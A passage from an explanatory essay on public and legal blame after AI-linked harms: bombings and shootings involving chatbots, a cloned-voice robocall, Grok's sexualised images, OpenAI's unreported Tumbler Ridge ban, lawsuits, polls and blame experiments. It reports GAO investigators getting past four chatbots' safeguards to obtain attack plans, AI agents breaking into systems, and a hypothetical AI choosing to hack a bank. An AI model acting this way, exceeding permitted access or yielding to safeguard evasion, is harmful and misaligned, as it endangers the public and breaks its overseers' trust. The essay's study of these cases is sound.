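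That defence is partly convincing, because a Special Forces soldier could probably have found the same information elsewhere. But it does not address the sheriff's other worry, that nobody in government was able to notice. Police showed reporters some of the questions, and Tom's Hardware counted more than 17 asked within an hour.

The explosion's link to AI returned to the news at least once, in February 2026, when the local news site Hoodline (2026) discussed it in an article about whether AI companies should alert the police. Hoodline reported that the companies still had no standard channel for doing so. Two months earlier, a coalition of state attorneys general had sent technology companies a letter asking for stronger safeguards, but it was not binding.

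AI received little attention in news coverage of the Palm Springs bombing. On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus died when he set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in the Californian city, injuring four people. Early coverage, such as Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025), focused on his nihilistic views. In June prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with helping him. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (2025) mentions well below the headline that Bartkus had asked an AI chat application about explosives. Prosecutors did not name the application, so reporters had no obvious company to question.

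The case against Park rested on the allegation that he had sent ammonium nitrate to Bartkus, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The Department of Homeland Security had still not regulated the sale of this fertiliser, 18 years after Congress told it to. Park died in custody that month, so there was no trial at which more about the chatbot might have come out.

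General opinion about AI did not visibly change after either explosion. In Pew Research Center's polls, 51 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in August 2024, and 50 per cent were in June 2025. Both explosions happened between those polls, as did the shooting at Florida State University, whose suspect had also used ChatGPT. Fear of AI-assisted attacks in particular could have risen without changing the answers to this general question. The share had risen much more between December 2022 and August 2023, from 38 to 52 per cent, but the arrival of ChatGPT is a much more likely reason for that than Chail's case.

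### A cloned voice

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to stay at home. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ruled unanimously that a 1991 law against automated calls with artificial voices also covers AI-generated voices (Swenson, 2024). Callers who use such voices without consent now risk fines and lawsuits.

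The call probably hastened a decision the FCC was already moving toward. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and illegal calls in November 2023. Attorneys general from 26 states had sent comments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024). Because the 1991 law already covered "artificial" voices, the FCC did not have to wait for Congress.

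Officials directed their anger at the caller. The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, said in New Hampshire Public Radio's *The FCC says AI voices in robocalls are illegal* (2024), "We're putting the fraudsters behind these robocalls on notice." The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million, and a telephone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. The FCC's ruling on AI voices put no duties on companies that sell voice-cloning software. Kramer said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, so he may have staged the calls as a small warning. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

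### Fake sexual images and the Take It Down Act

Also in January 2024, AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post had more than 47 million views before X removed it. Microsoft changed its image generator to prevent similar abuse, and American politicians called for new laws.

Less famous victims did much of the campaigning. Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey were 14 when boys at their schools used AI to make fake nude pictures of them and other girls. Both pressed Congress to act. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

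The House had passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. Digital-rights groups objected that people could use the removal process against lawful posts, because websites have so little time to check a complaint. The Act punishes the person who publishes an image and puts duties on the website, but it places no new obligations on the company whose software made the image.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into X. Reports surfaced in May 2025 that users were asking it to undress women in photographs, and by late December such requests had become a trend on X. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, and some showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more, which a campaign group estimated from a sample.

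xAI's position was that the users were at fault. Its terms made them "responsible for" what Grok produced, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026), and Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. If people mainly blame whoever meant the harm, this should have been persuasive.

On 9 January X limited the image feature in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, a change that victims and lawmakers called "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok for between five days and about three weeks. California's attorney general opened an investigation and urged xAI to act immediately. X then announced that Grok would stop producing images of real people undressed wherever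 such images were illegal (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people*).

xAI was an easier target than its users, who were numerous and often anonymous. It was also much more involved in the harm than Johnson & Johnson had been in the Tylenol murders. Its own software made the pictures and posted them on its network, and it could have switched the feature off. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the company removed safeguards or chose not to build them because it wanted to move fast and seem edgy. In Deborah Stone's terms, she treats the company's part as intentional, even though users made the requests.

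A YouGov survey taken during the scandal found that 96 per cent of Britons thought AI companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87 per cent said the same about adults. Yet views of Musk and X had hardly changed. Musk's rating, which had little room to fall, was 13 per cent favourable and 73 per cent unfavourable, about the same as the previous September.

Young people can worry about one misuse of AI and still use it and think it helps them. In Nominet's survey *Almost all young Brits use AI*, published in February 2026, 60 per cent of those aged 8 to 17 worried that someone might use AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. But 97 per cent used AI tools, and 58 per cent thought AI made their lives better. The survey cannot show whether Grok had increased the worry.

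### Slow cases and a new ban

Regulators opened cases within days but have been slow to finish them. Ofcom, the British regulator, began its case on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). It can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. By mid-October it had only narrowed the case to illegal content, and by December the European Commission had not decided its own case. Meanwhile, Jess Asato, a Labour MP whose image users had sexualised, asked the High Court for an order requiring permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

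New rules came before penalties. In the week Ofcom opened its case, the British government said it would bring into force a 2025 law that made creating such images an offence. In September Ofcom (2026) warned all platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

On 2 December the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Unlike the Take It Down Act, the ban targets suppliers. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against making such images, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Grok helped bring about the ban.

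Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule. Existing law already required X to assess the risks of its services, and X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports. Her case is good for X, but the duties she describes apply to very large platforms, and many "nudification" sites are small. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular still accessible the day after the ban began, but one day is too soon to judge the ban.

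### What separates the cases

Four differences might explain why some of these cases led to rules:

| Case | Did the harm consist of something AI made? | Could the public see or hear it? | Did victims campaign? | Did the chats or requests come out? | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor | No | No | No | Yes | None known |
| Las Vegas | No | No | No | Partly | None known |
| Palm Springs | No | No | No | Barely | None known |
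| Cloned voice | Yes | Yes | No | Not relevant | FCC ruling, 2024 |
| Fake images in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not relevant | Take It Down Act, 2025 |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, many were public | British offence brought into force, 2026 |

The number of deaths does not explain the pattern. The two bombers killed only themselves and Chail hurt nobody, but a low toll does not rule out a quick legal response, since the fake Biden call caused no physical harm and led to the fastest ruling.

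AI was also not strictly necessary in the cases that led to rules. Kramer could have hired an impressionist, and people were faking nude photographs long before image generators, though AI made both much cheaper and faster. It is more useful to distinguish cases by whether the AI's output was itself the harm. In the fake Biden call, the harm came from the cloned voice itself, whereas Chail would still have had a crossbow and a plan without AI.

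Publishing the chats was not enough to cause lasting public concern. The judge quoted Chail's messages and the Las Vegas police displayed some of Livelsberger's, but both sets suggested that the chatbot had played a secondary part. Chats may matter more when they show that a company knew of a danger. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Owen and Hayes, cites Grok and the 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as reasons for new Canadian rules. OpenAI had banned the perpetrator of the shooting months earlier without telling the police.

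Organised victims can make up for the lack of a visible product. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots. Parents whose teenage children had died by suicide had campaigned for such a law, using the children's chats as evidence. The robocall case shows that a campaign is not always necessary, at least when a regulator already has the power to act.

A narrow remedy also helps. Legislators can ban nudification without touching the rest of a chatbot, much as the US government tried to ban bump stocks without banning rifles. It is harder to write a rule for a chatbot that answers a future bomber's questions. Refusing all such questions would also turn away students and novelists, and might achieve little if the answers are in a library. Requiring companies to report suspicious users would mean monitoring everyone's conversations. Owen and Hayes want chatbots regulated, but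 would start with how companies design them. They warn against starting with reporting because of the threat to privacy and constitutional rights.

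## The Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge shootings

In June 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned the account of a person who killed eight people eight months later in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI did not tell the police when it banned her account. The suspect in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 had also used ChatGPT, but that case drew little attention to AI until state prosecutors examined his chats a year later. Victims, a Canadian province and the state of Florida have since sued OpenAI.

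| Date | Tumbler Ridge | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | Shooting kills two people |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account without telling police | |
| February 2026 | Shooting kills eight people; the ban becomes public; a federal minister meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | |
| April 2026 | Altman apologises | State opens a criminal investigation into OpenAI |
| June 2026 | | State sues OpenAI and Altman |
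| September 2026 | Thirty more people sue; OpenAI asks for dismissal; British Columbia sues | State asks a judge to halt new OpenAI models |
| December 2026 | Judge orders the release of most of the chats | No reported ruling on the halt |

### A ban without a report

OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations in which Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. The company decided that the messages did not show the "credible and imminent planning" its policy required. It closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another and kept using ChatGPT.

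On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Ten days later Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban and OpenAI's decision not to refer her to the police.

Within days, Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened regulation. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, met Altman, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should know. OpenAI wrote to the government that under its new rules it would report exchanges like Van Rootselaar's, and promised a direct line to Canadian police. Giansante complained in late May that the company had still not provided a plan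 for meeting these commitments.

In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

OpenAI could not present itself as a fellow victim the way Johnson & Johnson had after the Tylenol murders, because its staff had read the attacker's messages and argued about them. Many Canadians thought the company had been at least careless, in Deborah Stone's terms.

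### The California lawsuits

The family of a badly injured girl was among the first to sue OpenAI for negligence. At the start of September, survivors and witnesses brought 30 more cases, making 37 in all, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby said these cases resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation, as The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports.

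OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss, Weichel (2026) reported on 18 September in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The company argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It wrote that the shooting raised questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Although the argument was about where to hold the trial, it also named four other institutions that might have prevented the attack. Giansante, who wants stricter rules for AI companies, agrees that mental-health support and access to weapons matter in such cases.

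Three days later the province announced its own lawsuit in San Francisco. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said it had sued in the United States because OpenAI had made its decision there. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in the filing, as quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

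No court has tested these allegations. The claim about the telephone call will be hard to prove because the call would have come eight months before the attack, and nobody can be sure what the police would have done about messages that described violence but may not have broken any law. In a brief statement on the lawsuit, OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and promised to keep working with governments and police.

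For most of 2026 the public knew that OpenAI had found the conversations alarming but not what ChatGPT had written in them. Criticism therefore centred on the company's silence. OpenAI refused the province's request for the records. In the autumn the magazine Mother Jones published two articles about the chats, which included conversations about weapons. Sharma found the details "deeply disturbing", according to The Canadian Press's *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

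On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chats be released on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she rejected OpenAI's reasons for secrecy. The company had cited the police investigation and the province's privacy law, but the police had not asked the court to seal the records and the province opposed sealing them. Corley wrote that "a central issue" was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems.

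That issue could shift concern from the supplier, OpenAI, to the instrument, ChatGPT. If the chats mainly show a user talking about violence, people can go on blaming OpenAI for failing to report her. If they show that ChatGPT made her more dangerous, people have a reason to worry about chatbots even when the supplier reports everything it should. Jaswant Singh Chail's published messages did not shift concern in this way after the Windsor Castle case, but he had formed his plan before he started using the chatbot, and nobody died.

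There was no reported ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss by 5 December.

### Florida's delayed response

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Investigators say the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, used the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. Prosecutors charged him with murder and said they would seek the death penalty.

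On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed Ikner's chats. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

The Tumbler Ridge shooting, as well as the chats, may help explain the timing. It had been in the news for two months and had shown that a supplier could become the main target of anger after a shooting. But this connection is a guess, because Uthmeier's announcement does not mention the Canadian case.

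His legal theory is that OpenAI may have been an accomplice. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. The state demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten themselves or others, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

Intent is the main obstacle to this theory. Florida juries normally have to find that an accomplice consciously intended the crime, and a company that failed to foresee a shooting did not intend one. ChatGPT is not a person and cannot stand trial. The demand for names suggests that prosecutors wanted to know who had made the relevant decisions. There are no publicly known charges against the company.

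OpenAI denied responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". She added that the company had shared information with the police on its own initiative (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). OpenAI had made much the same argument about public information after the Las Vegas explosion. The argument is a better defence in Florida than in Canada, where the main complaint is about information the company did not share.

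Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The lawsuit goes well beyond the university shooting, accusing the company of spurring young people to crime and violence, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked a judge in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also asked the judge to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, prevent the company from misrepresenting how safe the chatbot is, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention. In the motion, he also objects to ChatGPT's use of the first person and argues that OpenAI's own leaders have publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling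 it safe* that Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

Uthmeier had political reasons to act. The governor had appointed him, and he was seeking election that November, five weeks after he filed the motion. Suing a technology company also lets a Republican respond to a shooting without proposing new gun laws. But the anger at OpenAI is not limited to his party. Eby, who leads a left-of-centre party in Canada, has been just as harsh.

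### What Canadians told pollsters

Four online polls show that many Canadians want rules for AI, but they do not show that the shooting increased this support. The polling company Leger asked about regulation six months before Tumbler Ridge (Karadeglija, 2025) and about age limits three months after it (Narcity, *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*). The Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit research organisation, asked about reporting users in *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) and about regulation in *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026).

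| Dates and pollster | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 August 2025, Leger | 1,518 | Should governments regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use? | 85% agree, 57% strongly |
| 11–17 March 2026, Angus Reid | 4,005 | Must companies like OpenAI report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics? | 32% yes, even if only potentially illegal; 45% yes, if illegal; 9% no |
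| 1–4 May 2026, Leger | 1,848 | Restrict AI chatbots for children under 16? | 69% support |
| 7–11 May 2026, Angus Reid | 1,680 | Must governments regulate AI heavily, even if it slows development, or leave it to companies? | 68% regulate heavily; 16% leave it to companies |

The difference between 85 and 68 per cent does not show that support for regulation fell after the shooting, because the two polls asked different questions. Leger's question mentioned only benefits, and almost anyone can agree with "ethical and safe use". Angus Reid asked about *heavy* regulation, gave slower development as a drawback and offered an alternative. A person whose view had not changed could easily have said yes in August and no in May. The 68 per cent also cannot be treated as a reaction to Tumbler Ridge. Angus Reid's report on that poll, published on 2 June, discusses jobs and data centres instead, and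 45 per cent of respondents expected AI to significantly reduce the number of available jobs.

Of the four polls, only the March one included a question directly about a problem raised by the shooting. Some 77 per cent wanted a legal duty to report at least some users, but they disagreed about how far it should go. A duty limited to illegal activity might not have covered Van Rootselaar, because describing violent scenarios to a chatbot is not necessarily a crime. Only the 32 per cent who would include "potentially illegal" use clearly supported a rule that could have led to a report in her case. This stricter option was chosen by 43 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women aged 55 and over, but by only 17 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women under 35.

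Leger did not ask in its May poll why people wanted age limits. Andrew Enns, a vice-president of the company, suggested the Tumbler Ridge shooting and American court verdicts against Meta and Google as possible reasons. The shooting is probably not the main reason, because 70 per cent also supported age limits for social media, almost the same share as for chatbots. In its March research, Angus Reid found similar support for banning under-16s from social media in the United States (72 per cent) and Canada (75 per cent).

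To measure the effect of the shooting, a pollster would need to have asked Canadians the same question shortly before and after it. Even that would not show whether any new concern will last, since only ten months have passed.

### Tests of four chatbots

On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators had posed as ordinary users that spring and asked for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that all four chatbots produced workable plans in less than 12 hours. Two were for mass-casualty attacks and two for attacks on the electricity grid. Each chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews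 with experts.

The results weaken OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT only supplies public information. GAO agreed that the information was not new, but the chatbots turned it into a plan within hours, when the same work might otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO cautioned that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience. A would-be attacker who can find every fact in a library may still lack the patience or skill to combine them. However, the tests do not show how much help Ikner or Van Rootselaar received, and someone with a workable plan must still carry it out.

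The tests hurt nobody but prompted a response in Congress, as the harmless laboratory lapses of 2014 had in the White House. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had requested the investigation, is due to take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027. She announced that one of her first hearings would be on the risks of AI. She thought it was a question of "when — not if" someone would use AI in a major attack, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). The companies mostly replied that they were still improving their safeguards.

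On 3 December, a coalition of American prosecutors called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, so the prosecutors' concern about chatbots and guns covered users who might harm themselves as well as those who might attack others. They asked companies to block help with gun violence, have people review high-risk conversations, alert emergency services when necessary and publish their policies on firearms, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026).

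### Four demands

Politicians, victims and campaigners have responded to the shootings with four main demands: that companies report dangerous users, that governments keep minors away from chatbots, that courts or legislators punish companies, and that OpenAI stop developing new models. Someone can support any one of these and oppose the rest, because each is based on a different view of what causes the danger.

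People who want AI companies to report users see the user as the danger and the company as a witness. Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who may have to warn of a dangerous patient. Eby has said that companies should not decide on their own whether to report such concerns. The Tumbler Ridge case also gives a practical reason for reporting, because a ban alone did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT or alert anyone who could visit her home.

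The difficulty is choosing a threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose a company's reviewers flag 10,000 people in a year for violent conversations, and five of them are planning an attack. If the company reports everyone, the police receive the names of 9,995 people who were writing fiction, venting or showing off. If it waits for signs of an imminent attack, it avoids reporting nearly all of those people but may miss the five. Solomon's idea of letting outside experts judge the flagged conversations would leave this trade-off in place, but it would take the decision away from a company with a commercial interest in its users' trust. It would also expose more people's private conversations to strangers, the kind of harm that worries Owen and Hayes.

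Some proposals would address the danger by keeping young people off chatbots. The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and nearby Prince George asked governments to ban AI tools for children under 16. Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, announced a similar plan, and in May the federal government was considering whether to cover chatbots in its promised online harms bill. But a ban for children under 16 would not have applied to Van Rootselaar, who was at least 17 when OpenAI closed her first account, or to Ikner, who was 20 at the time of the Florida shooting. Florida's proposal to exclude everyone under 18 might have covered Van Rootselaar in June 2025 if it had applied in Canada and OpenAI had known her real age. The case for age limits is stronger for other harms, such as suicides among teenagers who used chatbots.

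The lawsuits and the criminal investigation are attempts to punish the supplier. Uthmeier has also called for a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The threat of damages could make companies more careful without the government specifying every safeguard. It could also make them report far too many users, because they would fear paying for one missed attacker more than making thousands of needless reports. People who want to punish OpenAI for ignoring a warning can still think that a well-run company could offer the same chatbot safely.

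Only the demand to stop development clearly treats AI itself as the danger, and Florida's argument for it does not rest on the shooting alone. The September motion also cites incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into computer systems or tried to. They include a breach at Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), an attack on the coding service RubyGems, and attempts to hack US government websites. These incidents are closer to accidents than to deliberate attacks, because the problem was the software's behaviour and not a criminal user. A murder first led Florida's prosecutors to investigate OpenAI, but to argue for a halt, the state needed evidence that the models could be dangerous even when no user meant harm.

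The halt would also be less drastic than it sounds. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that it would be temporary and would end once additional safety measures were in place. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports Uthmeier's complaint that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology, which is partly a judgement about OpenAI. An order against OpenAI would leave Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, free to keep developing models, although GAO's investigators obtained attack plans from their chatbots too.

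## Whom people blame when a user does harm with AI

After the shootings, Florida blamed OpenAI, while OpenAI pointed to police, schools and mental-health services. Researchers have put similar questions to people who, unlike Florida and OpenAI, had no stake in the answer. They described a crime that involved an AI system and varied who decided to commit it.

### The bank-hacking story

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American volunteers about a widely used AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The bank and its customers lost millions of dollars. A user named Henry Brown had set off the events by talking to the AI. Participants rated how much each party had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. Each rating had its own scale from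 0 to 100, so a participant could blame both Brown and the AI completely.

In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, Brown was a malicious user who told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In the second, he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. In the third, he only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI set itself the goal of getting money and chose the crime.

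When Brown ordered the crime, participants gave him an average of 87 points for blame and the AI 47, although the AI had found the security flaws and moved the money. When he had only asked for money, they gave him 50 and the AI 74. The ratings in the third version were almost the same as in the second, with 49 for Brown and 73 for the AI.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the shift to the AI's greater autonomy and to who intended the crime. Their design cannot separate the two, because Brown meant to rob the bank only in the version where the AI had the least freedom. But the AI had more freedom in the third version than in the second, and the ratings barely changed, so people may care less about how autonomous an AI is than about who chose to do wrong.

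Another experiment reversed the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he obeyed, people still gave him 87 points for blame and gave the AI 57. When the AI only told him to make money and he chose the crime, they gave him 94 and the AI about 26. People will blame an AI for choosing a crime, but they blame a human more for the same choice.

### A developer who knew, or never checked

Another experiment, with about 80 people per version, added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the crime, the developer had learned from its security tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where he only asked for money, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

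| Who chose the crime | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User; no developer in the story | 87 | 47 | – |
| AI; no developer in the story | 50 | 74 | – |
| User; developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI; developer did not test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

*Average blame, from 0 to 100, in Carro and Lagnado's experiments*

In the scenario where the crime was ordered, participants rated the developer almost as much a cause of the losses as Brown (78 points against 86), and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They blamed Brown more, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm.

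When the AI chose the crime, the developer got the most blame. The detailed results put the developer 14 points ahead of the AI, although one sentence in the paper's discussion could be read as ranking the AI first. Brown's blame fell from 50 to 36 when the story included a developer, even though he had also been careless in that version. The AI's blame did not change significantly. A negligent company seems to reduce the blame on an innocent user, but not on a malicious one.

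Participants blamed a developer that ignored a warning about as much as one that failed to look for warnings. Both developers had done something wrong, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a company that had tested its AI carefully, or had exposed the misuse itself, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage campaign.

### Applying the results to real cases

An attack planned with a chatbot most resembles the ordered crime, so people would probably blame the attacker most and a company that ignored a warning almost as much. The anger at OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge fits the prediction about the company. The chatbot might get less blame than the AI in the story because it would only have given advice. The experiments also don't account for the attacker's death, which probably mattered in Tumbler Ridge because people could still question and sue the company.

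Blame is harder to predict when the AI is more autonomous, because none of the versions combined a malicious user with an AI that chose the crime. If Brown had wanted to ruin the bank and told the AI to do it by any means, his malice would probably keep his blame close to 87, while the AI's might rise towards 74 because it had chosen the method. If so, people would blame more capable agents more without blaming the users who misuse them any less.

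The version in which Brown only asked for money is close to an AI accident, since no human intended the harm. Here people put most of the blame on the developer and the AI, which fits the idea that accidents make people distrust a technology and its supplier. This may also help explain why Florida cited similar incidents when it asked a judge to halt new OpenAI models.

These predictions are based on a single story about stolen money, in which nobody was hurt. The participants were English-speaking volunteers from an online panel, and they learned for certain who had done what, which people rarely know after a real attack. They rated blame rather than fear, and someone could hold Brown entirely responsible and still worry that another user would give the same order.

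### Results that conflict

When people have to divide a fixed amount of fault, most give the AI none. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm, such as an AI that deleted a business's data. Participants had to split 100 per cent of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI itself. Only 36 per cent assigned the AI any fault in either of their two cases.

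Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the blame again. One participant had originally given 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. This participant now gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The company's share fell, although it would have risen to 55 per cent if the company had taken on the AI's share.

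That was an extreme case, but in 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. This is partly arithmetic, because the other shares have to grow when the AI's is removed. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift away from the company in 27 per cent of the verdicts. Blame for an AI does not automatically pass to its supplier, which could matter if any of the lawsuits against OpenAI reach a jury.

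The fixed total probably explains much of the contrast with the bank story, where participants could blame the AI without blaming Brown any less. Nguyen and colleagues also trained their participants in the legal meaning of fault, which may have made them more reluctant to assign it to software.

Earlier studies disagree on whether people blame machines more than humans. Nguyen and colleagues cite Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers had made a mistake, and Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more. Carro and Lagnado cite a study of mental-health care in which people judged humans and AI about equally. The answer seems to depend on the task and on what the human did.

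People can also blame the user when an AI misbehaves. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), many participants thought the person in the story should have understood the AI's limits or stopped using it. Others blamed the programmer.

### The wish to punish an AI

Ames and Fiske argued that people exaggerate intended harm because they want to punish the wrongdoer. An AI is an awkward target for punishment. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reviews the few studies on punishing AI. Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm, but doubted that this would work as retribution or deterrence and thought it might at best reform the system. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the payout to a computer program that had cheated them, though they later acknowledged that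 money meant nothing to it.

Ungless and colleagues warn that punishing the company instead may not satisfy victims who see the AI as the culprit. They call the possible result a "satisfaction gap", in which people still feel wronged after the courts have finished. If they are right, an AI accident could leave resentment that no arrest or fine would settle. But they present this as a question for research, and nobody has yet measured the gap's size or duration.

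Whom people blame is also a poor guide to how worried they are about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. The articles made participants more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety tests, but hardly changed how much responsibility they gave to users or developers. The results for the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive. The study took place in one session, so the changes in attitude might not have lasted.

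### Misuse, accidents and loss of control in polls

Besides misuse and accidents, experts worry about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

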